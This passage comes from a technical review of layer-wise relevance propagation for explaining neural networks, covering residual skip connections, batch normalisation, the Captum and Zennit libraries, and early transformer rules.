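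The gains were large for DenseNet-121, the 121-layer version of DenseNet. This is plausible, because LRP works very badly on this network without canonization. The gains also suggest that the benefits of the modified ReLU outweigh its side effect on inactive neurons.

The results for EfficientNet-B0, the smallest model of its family, were less clear-cut, and merging sometimes made the scores worse. One possible reason is that batch normalisation is only one of this network's difficulties. Its activation function can produce negative outputs, whereas the z+- and γ-rules were designed for activations that are zero or positive. EfficientNet also multiplies channels by factors that it computes from the image, and the basic rules do not cover multiplication. Merging fixes neither problem, and it changes the weights that the sign-dependent rules act on. The result also depends on the rule's settings,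 such as the size of γ, which Pahde and colleagues chose by a separate search.

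## Skip connections: dividing relevance where two paths are added (2019–2026)

Very deep networks are hard to train because signals and gradients degrade on their way through many layers. ResNet, introduced in 2015, made networks of more than 100 layers practical by building them from residual blocks. Each block runs a few convolutions on its input $x$ and then adds the input back:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + m), \qquad m = F(x), \qquad s = x \ \text{ or } \ s = Wx.$$

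Here $m$ comes from the main path, which contains the convolutions, and $s$ comes from the skip path. In most blocks the skip path carries the input unchanged. Blocks that change the image size or the number of channels apply a projection $W$ on the skip path, usually a 1×1 convolution, so that the two terms have the same shape.

When relevance $R$ arrives at one entry of $y$, LRP must divide it between the two paths. Conservation requires only that the two shares satisfy $R_s + R_m = R$. DenseNet needs no such division because it concatenates old and new channels instead of adding them. Most programs don't implement the addition as a separate layer, so LRP libraries have to expose it before they can apply a rule to it.

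### Signed shares and cancellation

An addition is a linear layer with two inputs and weights of 1, so LRP-0 applies to it directly:

$$R_s = \frac{s}{s+m}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{m}{s+m}\,R.$$

With $s=3$ and $m=1$, the skip path gets three quarters of the relevance. But when the two terms have opposite signs, their sum can be much smaller in magnitude than either. With $s=5$, $m=-4.9$ and $R=1$, the sum is 0.1 and the shares are 50 and −49. The shares add to 1, so conservation holds, but the total absolute relevance has risen from 1 to 99. If other neurons have relevances of around 1, this one dominates the map.

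The large numbers aren't simply wrong. Under LRP-0, a relevance of 1 at an activation of 0.1 means that the score has a slope of 10 there. Without the main path's −4.9, the activation would be 5, and at that slope the score would be 49 higher. The trouble starts further down, where the two shares have to meet again. Suppose the block erases one feature and writes a little of another in its place:

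$$m = -x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad x_1 = 5, \quad x_2 = 1.$$

The skip path carries $x_1$ and the main path computes $0.1\,x_2 - x_1$, so the sum is $0.1\,x_2$ and only $x_2$ matters. The signed split gives 50 to the skip path, which passes it to $x_1$, and −49 to the main path. If the main path uses LRP-0, the −49 splits into −50 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the totals are 0 and 1, which is correct. If the main path uses the z+-rule instead, $x_2$ receives the whole −49 because it makes the only positive contribution. The totals are then 50 and −49, which is useless. The signed split is therefore safest when both paths use the same signed rule, but many LRP setups use the z+-rule for convolutions.

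Cancellation also makes the explanation change abruptly. A contributor to the forum thread *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in PyTorch*, who had LRP running on ResNets, warned of continuity problems at the residual connections. In the example, as $m$ falls from −4.9 towards −5 with the slope still at 10, the sum approaches zero and the shares approach 50 and −50. Once the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and both shares jump to zero, although the network's output has changed smoothly.

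In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) proved that LRP-0 jumps in this way at any ReLU whose contributions cancel, while the z+-rule stays continuous there. They measured the effect on VGG-16, which has no skip connections. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the images barely changed the class score, but it changed the LRP-0 heatmaps by 1.5% and the z+ heatmaps by 0.06%.

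The ε-rule helps only if ε is comparable to the sum. In the example, ε = 0.01 reduces the shares to 45.5 and −44.5. With ε = 0.1 they are 25 and −24.5, and half the relevance is lost. *REACH* (2026), which explains a network for estimating radio channels between vehicles, rejects the ε-rule partly for this reason. The denominator nears zero when the two paths cancel or when both are weak because the signal has faded. *REACH* uses gradient × input, which passes the gradient through the addition without any division. This removes the risk of numerical overflow, but it doesn't make the shares smaller, because a slope of 10 multiplied by 5 and −4.9 still gives 50 and −49.

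### Equal, absolute and positive shares

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, proposed two splits that keep both shares small. Symmetric splitting gives each path $R/2$. Ratio-based splitting divides relevance by absolute values:

$$R_s = \frac{|s|}{|s|+|m|}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|m|}{|s|+|m|}\,R.$$

The table compares these with the standard rules, assuming an incoming relevance of 1. Each cell lists the skip path's share first, then the main path's.

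| Split | $s=3$, $m=1$ | $s=5$, $m=-4.9$ | $s=0$, $m=2$ | $s=-3$, $m=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 50, −49 | 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | 0.73, 0.24 | 25, −24.5 | 0, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.24 |
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Absolute values | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| z+-rule | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 | 0, 2 | −0.75, −0.25 |

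The equal split ignores the activations, so it can send half of the relevance to a neuron that was switched off, as in the third column. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), a paper on predicting how long equipment will last, still divides relevance equally at residual additions. It calls this LRP-0, although LRP-0 gives equal shares only when the two terms are equal.

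Splitting by absolute values agrees with LRP-0 whenever the two terms have the same sign. When the signs differ, it keeps the shares small by ignoring the signs. In the second column, the main path lowers the sum from 5 to 0.1, yet it receives a positive relevance of 0.49. A reader of the heatmap would mistake the features that suppressed the neuron for evidence in favour of the answer. In the erasing example, with the z+-rule on the main path, $x_1$ gets 0.51 even though the result doesn't depend on it. That is a much smaller error than 50 and −49, but the reader can no longer tell from the shares which path raised the activation and which lowered it.

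### Was LRP missing a rule for ResNet?

Otsuki and colleagues said that traditional LRP did not support residual networks, and presented their work as the extension that did. They acknowledged that the original method works for skip connections that carry the input unchanged, so their objection concerns skip connections that project the input.

Otsuki and colleagues' contribution is better described as a new way of dividing relevance than as the first, even for skip connections with a projection. A projection is a convolution, which LRP's basic rules already cover. Motzkus and colleagues had already evaluated LRP on ResNet18 in 2022. In January 2024, six months before Otsuki and colleagues' paper, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* described an implementation for all the standard ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers. At each addition, it uses the signed split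 for the ε-rule and the positive split for the z+-rule. It then sends each share down its own path, through the projection if there is one, and adds the two results at the block's input. The paper calls this the standard procedure and cites a 2019 overview of LRP by several of its inventors.

The ISNet uses the signed split in training a classifier to ignore image backgrounds. Training penalises relevance that falls on the background, so the heatmaps must be stable enough to optimise. One experiment used ResNet50 and photographs of 120 dog breeds, with a number identifying the breed added to each background. Scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary classifier scored 1 on test images with the numbers, 0.55 without them and 0.45 when the numbers were misleading. The Selective ISNet, which uses the ε-rule, scored 0.80 in all three cases, and 0.90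 when training also penalised heatmaps at intermediate layers.

A variant that penalised gradient × input did not train properly and scored 0.55. *Faster ISNet* attributes this to the noise of gradient × input in deep networks. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the additions, but it suggests that the ε-rule can be stable on a 50-layer ResNet and that the choice in *REACH* may be less safe for very deep networks.

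*Faster ISNet* also describes LRP-Flex, a shortcut that needs no separate rule for the addition. It only multiplies the gradient at every ReLU by the ε-rule's factor $a/(a+\varepsilon)$, where $a$ is the ReLU's output. At the end of a residual block, $a$ is the sum of the two paths. In the example with ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.1/0.11, or 0.91, which reduces the slope from 10 to 9.1. Multiplying the slope by 5 and −4.9 gives 45.5 and −44.5, the same shares as the explicit ε-rule. The signed split is still common. For example, *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) treats residual sums as linear layers under the ε-rule to explain PIDNet, which labels every pixel of an image.

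### What improved the scores on ResNet-50

Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks, four of them with projections. They used the z+-rule for the convolutions, the pooling and the final linear layer, and split relevance by absolute values at every addition. They passed relevance unchanged through the ReLUs and batch normalisation layers. In channels with a negative scale, this can assign relevance to the wrong inputs, as it can in any network that uses the z+-rule without merging batch normalisation into the convolutions.

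The tests used 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The main score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with missing pixels set to zero. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, two of the rival methods, build coarse maps from a late convolutional layer. The others assign a value to each pixel by working back through the network.

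| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Difference, ImageNet | Difference, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.052 | 0.062 | −0.011 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.056 | 0.063 | −0.007 | 0.006 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.115 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| Score-CAM | 0.488 | 0.133 | 0.355 | 0.457 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.371 | 0.453 |
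| Otsuki and colleagues | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 | 0.582 |

The new method clearly outperformed the methods it was compared with on both datasets. But it also included a step called Heat Quantization, which is unrelated to skip connections. This step divides the range of values in the finished heatmap into eight equal bands and gives all pixels in a band the same value. Otsuki and colleagues introduced it because the raw maps concentrated too much relevance on irrelevant regions.

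Their ablation on ImageNet varied how relevance was split between the two paths and whether the unchanged (identity) skip connections received any. If they received none, all the relevance at those additions went down the main path.

| Relevance to identity skips | Split | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| No | Absolute values | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
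| Yes | Equal | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| Yes | Absolute values | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

Sending relevance along the identity skips added 0.007 with the equal split and 0.035 with the absolute split. At the projections alone, the choice of split didn't change the result to three decimal places. This counts against the argument that projections were the case LRP couldn't handle.

A separate ablation showed that Heat Quantization alone raised the difference from 0.376 to 0.510, a gain of 0.134. The scores with quantization match those in the first two rows of the table, so the ablation apparently used the version without relevance on the identity skips. Quantization therefore raised the difference about four times as much as the best treatment of those skips did. Without quantization, that version scored about the same as Grad-CAM (0.371).

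The quantization gain is also unlikely to reflect a better explanation. Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, and rounding values into bands creates ties but never reverses the order of two pixels. The whole gain must therefore come from the order in which the program processed tied pixels. If it processed them row by row, for example, it would have inserted and deleted connected strips instead of scattered dots, and a classifier may recognise strips more easily. The high scores of the coarse Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps fit this hypothesis, though no experiment has tested it.

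The gap between 0.376 and the LRP baseline's 0.011 is harder to explain. Heat Quantization and relevance on the identity skips can't account for it, since the 0.376 version had neither. The choice of rule doesn't seem to be responsible either, because the baseline again scored 0.011 when Otsuki and colleagues ran it with the ε-rule after the eighth block and the z+-rule before it. The same mixture raised their own method from 0.545 to 0.644, a larger gain than any change of split had produced. The baseline may have treated the additions or the batch normalisation layers badly, in which case its score is weak evidence of how LRP performs on a properly prepared ResNet.

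Otsuki and colleagues confirmed on 100 images that the total relevance matched the predicted probability at three depths of the network. This shows that the program works as intended, but the equal split would pass the same check. The heatmaps had visible faults, with relevance scattered over the background under the equal split and grid patterns under the absolute split. For 311 of the 1,000 ImageNet images, the score was no better than Grad-CAM's average. Among the 100 worst, the highlighted area was too small in 40 cases, too large in 25 and in the wrong place in 35.

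### Rescaling each path

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tried to do without small denominators altogether. Apart from a constant for the size of the layer, their rule sends the following relevance from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{M_j}\,a_i w_{ij}\,R_j,$$

where $M_j$ is the number of inputs of neuron $j$. Since the rule doesn't divide by $z_j$, it conserves relevance only up to a factor. In a plain stack of layers this matters little, because a common factor doesn't affect the ranking of the inputs. A residual block has two paths with different layers, however, and each path acquires its own factor. If the program simply adds the results, the path with the larger numbers dominates and artefacts appear in the heatmap.

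Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each path before adding. Let $T$ be a path's total relevance at the addition and $T'$ its total after propagation to the block's input. The combined relevance is

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{skip}}\,\frac{T_{\text{skip}}}{T'_{\text{skip}}} + R_i^{\text{main}}\,\frac{T_{\text{main}}}{T'_{\text{main}}}.$$

The weakness is that $T'$ is a sum of positive and negative values, so it can be close to zero. A path that starts with a total of 6 and ends with 0.02, for instance, gets multiplied by 300. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that their method still divides by small numbers, though only at skip connections. Chefer, Gur and Wolf had used a related normalisation for transformers in 2021.

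Projections can also leave a grid in the heatmap, and rescaling changes its strength but not its pattern. When a projection halves the width and height of the image, its 1×1 convolution reads only one pixel in each 2×2 square. On the way back, all the relevance from the skip path lands on that pixel and the other three get none. Nyiri and Gibaru blame this step for most of the artefacts in the ResNet heatmaps of a 2021 paper on LRP. The grids that Otsuki and colleagues saw may have the same origin, although this wouldn't explain why they noticed them only with the absolute split.

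In a test on 2,000 images, Nyiri and Gibaru blacked out all but the most relevant pixels. ResNet50 recognised more of the images when they chose the pixels with their method than with the αβ-rule. They left out the ε-rule because it overflowed unless ε was larger than 1, and its explanations were then poor. *Faster ISNet* trained with ε = 0.01 on the same architecture. One possible reason for the difference is that the formula Nyiri and Gibaru print adds ε even when the sum is negative, which moves the denominator towards zero.

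### When both paths are negative

ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition. An active neuron there has a positive sum, so at least one of the two terms is positive and the z+-rule can assign relevance to it. Newer networks often have no activation function after the addition. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, passes the sum on unchanged, and both terms can be negative. Their sum can still be evidence for the answer if the next layer gives it a negative weight. But the z+-rule assigns relevance only to positive terms, so in that case the relevance disappears, as in the last column of the first table.

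Gibaru and Nyiri measured this loss on ConvNeXt-Tiny, using 200 photographs. The z+-rule lost a median of 45% of the output score at residual sums where both terms were negative. The rule itself causes this loss, so it occurs even when the implementation is correct.

They solve this with a fallback that divides relevance in proportion to the contributions when all contributions to a neuron have the same sign. For $s=-3$ and $m=-1$, the shares become 0.75 and 0.25, as under LRP-0. With this change, the z+-rule conserved the score on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

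The fallback also fixes the opposite problem in the αβ-rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron without negative contributions passes on twice the relevance it received. In a small network with an output of 6, this happened at one neuron, and the inputs received a total of 18. With the fallback, they received 6. Two positive terms at a residual addition are enough to cause the doubling, which can recur in block after block.

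Gibaru and Nyiri derive the fallback from a general theorem. Once a rule fixes the proportions in which each neuron divides its relevance, there is exactly one way to follow them through the network while conserving the score. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't determine which proportions to use. It also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

They tested faithfulness separately, by blurring patches of the image in order of relevance and measuring the area between the two perturbation curves. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the z+-rule with the fallback scored 0.216, the same as LRP-0, while gradient × input scored 0.063. LRP-0 and gradient × input differ here because the network contains smooth activation functions and layer normalisation. The best result, 0.249, came from a version that sends more relevance to positive contributions the more active the neuron is. On VGG-16 this version scored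 0.419, slightly below the plain z+-rule's 0.431, so its advantage may be specific to networks like ConvNeXt. With the fallback, the αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) conserved the net score, but the absolute relevance in its ConvNeXt heatmaps still grew to a median of 21 times the score.

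## How Captum, Zennit and similar libraries handle these layers (2018–2026)

Most people who use LRP call a software library instead of programming the rules themselves, so the library's defaults determine what happens at batch normalisation layers and residual additions. The two main libraries for PyTorch, the framework most researchers now use, are Captum and Zennit. Captum is a general collection of explanation methods that includes LRP, while Zennit specialises in LRP and related methods. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes Zennit's design. The current versions are Captum 0.9.0, released in April 2026 according to piwheels' *captum*, and Zennit 1.0.0.

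### Replacing the gradient with relevance

PyTorch represents a layer as an object called a module. PyTorch's differentiation engine, autograd, records every operation during the forward pass, then goes through the record in reverse during the backward pass and multiplies by the derivative of each operation. Users can attach hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls whenever data or gradients pass through a module. A hook can replace the gradient, and Captum and Zennit use this to compute LRP during the backward pass.

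Anders and colleagues describe how Zennit replaces gradients with relevances. Just before a module runs, a hook inserts an extra node that returns its input unchanged. Another hook, on the module's output, stores the value that arrives there during the backward pass. When the backward pass reaches the inserted node, Zennit applies the module's propagation rule to the stored value and overwrites the gradient with the result, which the layer below treats as its incoming gradient. If the backward pass starts with relevance at the output, autograd therefore carries relevances from the output back to the input.

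The inserted node is useful where two paths take the same activations as input, as at the start of a residual block. The node belongs to one module, so the rule changes only the values that module passes backward. Autograd then sums the values from both paths, as LRP does.

Captum runs the network forward twice. In the first pass it changes each layer's weights as the chosen rule requires. The γ-rule, for example, enlarges the positive weights. In the second pass, hooks give every layer its original activations, so the changed weights in one layer don't affect the inputs of the next. The backward pass then produces the relevances, and Captum restores the original weights.

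### What a plain + does to relevance

Both libraries attach their rules to modules, but programmers often write an addition as `a + b`. Autograd records and differentiates this operation correctly, but there is no module for a hook to attach to.

The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so autograd passes the full incoming value to both terms. This is correct for ordinary gradients. If the skip path carries 3 and the main path carries 1, an incoming gradient of 1 goes to both, and multiplying by the activations gives 3 and 1, each path's signed share of the sum. In Zennit, however, the incoming value is already a relevance, so if a relevance of 4 arrives, both paths receive 4 and the total becomes 8.

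The same thing happens with other operations written as functions. The table shows what autograd does when the incoming value is a relevance.

| Operation | Relevance arriving | Sent down by autograd | Sent down by a suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 1 |
| Average of 4 and 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| ReLU at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GELU at −1 | 1 | −0.08 | 1 |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 48 and 36 | depends on the rule |

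GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers, has a slightly negative slope at −1, so autograd reverses the sign of the relevance and removes most of it. The error with the average is harder to notice, because the total relevance stays correct while half of it goes to an inactive neuron. The error is worst for the product, and attention layers consist largely of products between activations. However, Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* lists concatenation, constant padding, cropping, indexing and slicing as operations whose ordinary gradient is already what LRP needs.

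In a ResNet, the doubling multiplies the relevance of every pixel by the same factor, because every route from the output to the input passes through all the residual additions, whether it takes the skip path or the main path in each block. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so a plain + in each one makes the relevance $2^8 = 256$ times larger than an equal split would. For ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, the factor is 65,536. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, and so does the heatmap once the program rescales the colours.

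Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* contains a setup described as attributing the residual connections equally instead of by contribution. Both paths do get equal relevance, but each gets the full amount instead of half. In a network where some routes pass through more additions than others, relevance would be scaled by different factors on different routes, which would distort the heatmap.

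In Captum, autograd also sends a full copy of the incoming gradient to both terms of a plain +. The relevance that reaches the pixels depends on how the hooks of the neighbouring modules rescale these copies, so its total may not be a simple multiple of the score. A faithfulness test that uses only the ranking of the pixels would miss a uniform factor in either library, but comparing the total relevance with the starting relevance would reveal it.

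The remedy is to give the addition its own module or function, so that a rule can be applied to it. Captum's module for this is `Addition_Module`, Zennit's is `Sum`, and LXT, a library for transformers, has users replace each `+` with the function `add2`.

### Captum's default rules

For each module that contains no other modules, Captum looks up the module's type in a table. It applies the ε-rule to linear layers, two-dimensional convolutions, max-pooling, two-dimensional average pooling, two-dimensional batch normalisation and `Addition_Module`. It passes relevance unchanged through ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and dropout. It raises an error for any other module without a rule of its own.

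The list is short, and a layer's type must match an entry exactly. One- and three-dimensional convolutions are missing. A GitHub user trying to explain a video classifier added three-dimensional convolutions to the list by hand, which removed the error, but the user wasn't sure that the results meant anything. `Flatten` only reshapes its input, yet it causes an error when it is a module. When it is written as a function, the library doesn't detect it, and this does no harm.

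Transformers fail this check because layer normalisation, GELU and word embeddings are missing from the table. PyTorch's own attention module also fails, because its last layer is a variant of the linear layer and so not an exact match. These errors prevent Captum from returning a meaningless heatmap. But if the programmer wrote the softmax, the GELU or the products inside attention as functions, Captum can't detect them. A user who removes the remaining errors by assigning the ε-rule to layer normalisation may then get a complete heatmap from a calculation that is wrong in several layers.

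Under Captum's defaults, batch normalisation does not need to be merged with the convolution before it. Captum applies the ε-rule to both layers, and with a small ε this gives nearly the same relevance shares as a merged layer.

This no longer holds if the user picks another rule for the convolutions. In the earlier example, $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the linear layer computes $z = x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and the normalisation computes $y = -z + 3 = 2$. If the output relevance is 2, the ε-rule sends −1 to $z$ and 3 to the constant. The z+-rule in the linear layer then gives all of the −1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. If the layers were merged, the z+-rule would instead give 2 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$. Captum has no tool for merging, so users who want the z+- or γ-rule should merge the layers themselves first.

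### Custom rules in Captum

Captum users can choose a rule for any module by setting its `rule` attribute, which overrides the default in Captum's table. Captum also includes rules besides the ε-rule, such as the γ-rule that foxai, another explanation library, imports from it. Its source code therefore contradicts Anders and colleagues, who write that Captum supports only the ε-rule and has no interface for custom rules. They are right that Captum has nothing like Zennit's tables for assigning rules to a whole network, although a short loop over the modules can do much the same job.

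At the end of each call, Captum deletes the `rule` attribute from every layer, including rules that the user set. Anyone explaining several images in separate calls therefore has to assign the custom rules again before each call. Otherwise, the next call uses the default ε-rule without a warning, or stops with an error if the layer isn't in Captum's table of default rules.

One of Captum's other rules, `Alpha1_Beta0_Rule`, should correspond to the z+-rule, but another user on GitHub noticed that it removes negative weights instead of negative contributions. The two are the same if all inputs are positive or zero, as they are after a ReLU. They differ in the first layer of most image classifiers, which receives standardised images with many negative pixel values. Suppose a neuron has inputs −2 and 1 with weights −3 and 1. The contributions are 6 and 1, so the z+-rule gives the first input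 86% of the relevance. Captum's version discards the weight of −3 and gives all the relevance to the second input.

The documentation is also wrong about the scale of the results. According to Captum's *LRP*, the attributions sum to one, and users need to multiply them by the output score to compare them with other implementations. The code already does this multiplication before returning them. For a score of 5, the attributions therefore sum to about 5, and a user who follows the documentation ends up with a sum of about 25.

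The function that checks conservation is consistent with the code. It subtracts the sum of the attributions from the score, and the result should be zero except for the relevance that ε absorbs. Biases, including the shifts in batch normalisation, can also absorb relevance, so a moderate difference isn't necessarily a mistake, but a sum many times larger than the score is a strong sign of one.

### Rules, composites and canonizers in Zennit

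Zennit divides relevance propagation into three parts. Rules determine how a module passes relevance down, composites assign rules to modules, and canonizers temporarily rewrite the network so that the rules can be applied correctly.

Its built-in rules include all those in the worked example with two hidden neurons. For the first layer, they include the flat rule, which divides relevance as if all inputs and weights were equal, and a rule for inputs with known limits, such as pixels. `Pass` sends relevance on unchanged, and `Norm` divides it in proportion to each input's share of a sum. By default the rules include biases, so a neuron with positive contributions of 4 and a positive bias of 1 passes on only four fifths of its relevance under the z+-rule. The option `zero_params='bias'` leaves biases out. This matters once batch normalisation has been merged into a ResNet's convolutions, because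 they have no biases before the merge.

A composite can choose rules by a module's type, name or position. `EpsilonPlus`, for example, uses the z+-rule for convolutions and the ε-rule for fully connected layers, and `EpsilonGammaBox` uses the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 for most convolutions. Both use `Norm` for average pooling and `Sum` modules, and `Pass` for activation functions. Users can put their own entries at the front of the table, and the composite applies the first entry that matches a module.

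If no entry matches a module, Zennit leaves the ordinary gradient in place, so it multiplies the relevance by the module's derivative. The documented mappings have no entry for batch normalisation, which suggests that an unmerged layer with a scale $s$ of 0.1 would remove nine tenths of the relevance. They have no entry for layer normalisation either, so Zennit would return a heatmap where Captum would stop with an error.

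Zennit's main canonizer, `SequentialMergeBatchNorm`, lists all modules in the order the programmer assigned them and merges each batch normalisation layer into the linear layer or convolution directly before it. It doesn't trace the data through the network, so according to its documentation, modules must be assigned in the order they are used, and activation functions must be modules.

The canonizer can change what the network computes if a ReLU between a convolution and batch normalisation is written as a function. Suppose the convolution outputs −2, the ReLU turns this into 0, and batch normalisation multiplies by 2 and adds 1, giving 1. The canonizer detects only the convolution and the normalisation, so it merges them. The merged layer outputs 2 × (−2) + 1 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the result changes from 1 to 0.

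DenseNet breaks the assumption about order in a different way. In its list of modules, each layer's first normalisation comes right after the previous layer's last convolution. But it acts on the outputs of all earlier layers together, so near the start of DenseNet-121 the normalisation has 96 channels while the convolution has 32. *Densenet canonizations* adds a check that the sizes match before merging. It also turns the network's final ReLU and pooling, which PyTorch's version writes as functions, into modules. The thresholded ReLU needs both changes to work.

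This proposal was still open in May 2024, when a reviewer asked for further changes. Zennit's documentation still lists canonizers for only two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet. The ready-made options for DenseNet are therefore the proposal's code or the ε-rule for batch normalisation, which *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision* suggested as a stopgap.

### ResNet-18 in both libraries

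ResNet-18 has one convolution at the start, eight residual blocks with two convolutions each, and a fully connected layer at the end. Three blocks also have a projection convolution on the skip path. Batch normalisation follows each of the 20 convolutions. In torchvision, PyTorch's collection of image models, each block ends with the line `out += identity`, a plain addition, and then applies the same ReLU module that it used between its two convolutions.

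Captum supports every module type in this network, so its table lookup does not flag the eight plain additions. The user has to edit the block, adding an `Addition_Module` to the constructor and changing the last addition to `out = self.add(out, identity)`. It is also safer to give each block a second ReLU module because, according to Captum's release notes as copied by Safety CLI, LRP raises an error if a network uses a module twice. The new modules have no weights, so the trained weights still load.

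The user then switches the network to evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its stored statistics, and creates an `LRP` object. Calling `attribute` with the image and the class index returns the relevances. The option `return_convergence_delta=True` adds the check on the total.

With these defaults, every layer uses the ε-rule or passes relevance on unchanged, so the result is nearly the same as gradient × input if ε is small. Users can compute gradient × input with a single backward pass through the original network, where the plain + causes no trouble. Captum's LRP is worth the extra editing mainly for users who choose other rules, and they need to merge batch normalisation first.

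Zennit's `ResNetCanonizer` edits the network so that the user doesn't have to. It merges the batch normalisation layers into the convolutions, adds a `Sum` module to every block, and replaces the block's forward method with one that uses `Sum`. The module takes a single array and adds along one of its dimensions, as the copy in tdhook shows, so the two paths have to be stacked into one array first. Stacking is harmless, because its gradient returns each part to the path it came from.

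ResNet-18 needs a different canonizer for its blocks than ResNet-50, because ResNet-50's blocks have three convolutions. Zennit added the ResNet-18 canonizer in version 0.4.0, according to its *Releases*. Users of earlier versions had to write their own or leave the plain additions in place.

The user passes the canonizer to a composite such as `EpsilonPlusFlat`, and the composite to an object called `Gradient`, which runs the forward and backward passes. The tutorial sets the starting relevance to a list of 1,000 numbers, with 1 for the class "lighthouse" and 0 for all the others. The relevances then add up to at most about 1, whereas in Captum they add up to the score, so comparing results from the two libraries directly requires rescaling. Summing the relevances over the three colour channels gives the heatmap. When the calculation ends, Zennit removes the hooks and restores the network.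 Its documentation warns against saving the network's weights before then, because the file would contain the merged weights.

The table compares the two setups.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Captum, defaults | Zennit, `EpsilonPlusFlat` with `ResNetCanonizer` |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | ε-rule | Flat rule |
| Other convolutions | ε-rule | z+-rule |
| Batch normalisation | ε-rule | Merged into the convolutions |
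| ReLU | Passed through | Passed through |
| Max-pooling | ε-rule | Ordinary gradient |
| Residual addition | ε-rule, after the user's edit | Signed split (`Norm`) |
| Average pooling | ε-rule | Signed split (`Norm`) |
| Fully connected layer | ε-rule | ε-rule |
| Starting relevance | The score | 1 |

Both libraries use the signed split at the additions. When the two paths nearly cancel, this split is safest with signed rules in the other layers, as in Captum's default setup. Zennit pairs it with the z+-rule in the convolutions, a combination that gave useless results in the earlier example of a block that erases one feature and writes another. How much this matters depends on how often the paths in a trained network nearly cancel. Users who see extreme values can write a custom rule for `Sum`, such as a split by absolute values, and put it at the front of the composite.

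The tutorial's other ResNet-18 setup, which uses the plain +, has no canonizer and passes relevance unchanged through batch normalisation. It avoids the extreme shares, but it treats an inactive path like an active one and ignores negative scales. The tutorial loads a network with random weights by default, so its heatmaps don't help in choosing between the setups until the user switches to trained weights.

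### Libraries for other frameworks

Anders and colleagues consider iNNvestigate the closest alternative to Zennit. This 2018 library for TensorFlow and Keras includes the common LRP rules and their recommended combinations, but it lacks canonization, and adding a rule or assigning rules in a new way takes considerable work. DeepExplain, for the same frameworks, has only the ε-rule, and its developers have not maintained it since August 2020. The LRP Toolbox, an early collection of rules for Caffe, Matlab and Python, no longer has active developers either.

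RelevancePropagation.jl works with Flux, a neural network library for the programming language Julia. Its *API Reference* describes composites much like Zennit's, some with the same names. The `canonize` function merges batch normalisation into the preceding layer if no activation function separates them. Any batch normalisation that remains passes relevance on unchanged, whereas Zennit would fall back on the ordinary gradient. Skip connections are easier to handle than in PyTorch because Flux has a separate layer type for them, and users can assign rules to the layers inside. The standard composites also include a rule for layer normalisation from Ali and colleagues, and `canonize` splits each such layer in two so that its learned scale and shift can have their own rule.

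## First rules for attention and layer normalisation (2019–2022)

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, contain attention and layer normalisation, which the basic rules cannot handle. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or image patches, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately. In the original design, a skip connection adds each part's input to its output, and layer normalisation is then applied to the sum.

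### How an attention head works

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The original transformer has eight per layer. Each head multiplies every token's embedding by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $v$. To compute its output at position $j$, the head compares that position's query with the key of every token $i$. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

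$$q_{ij} = \frac{Q_j\cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(q_{kj})}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i.$$

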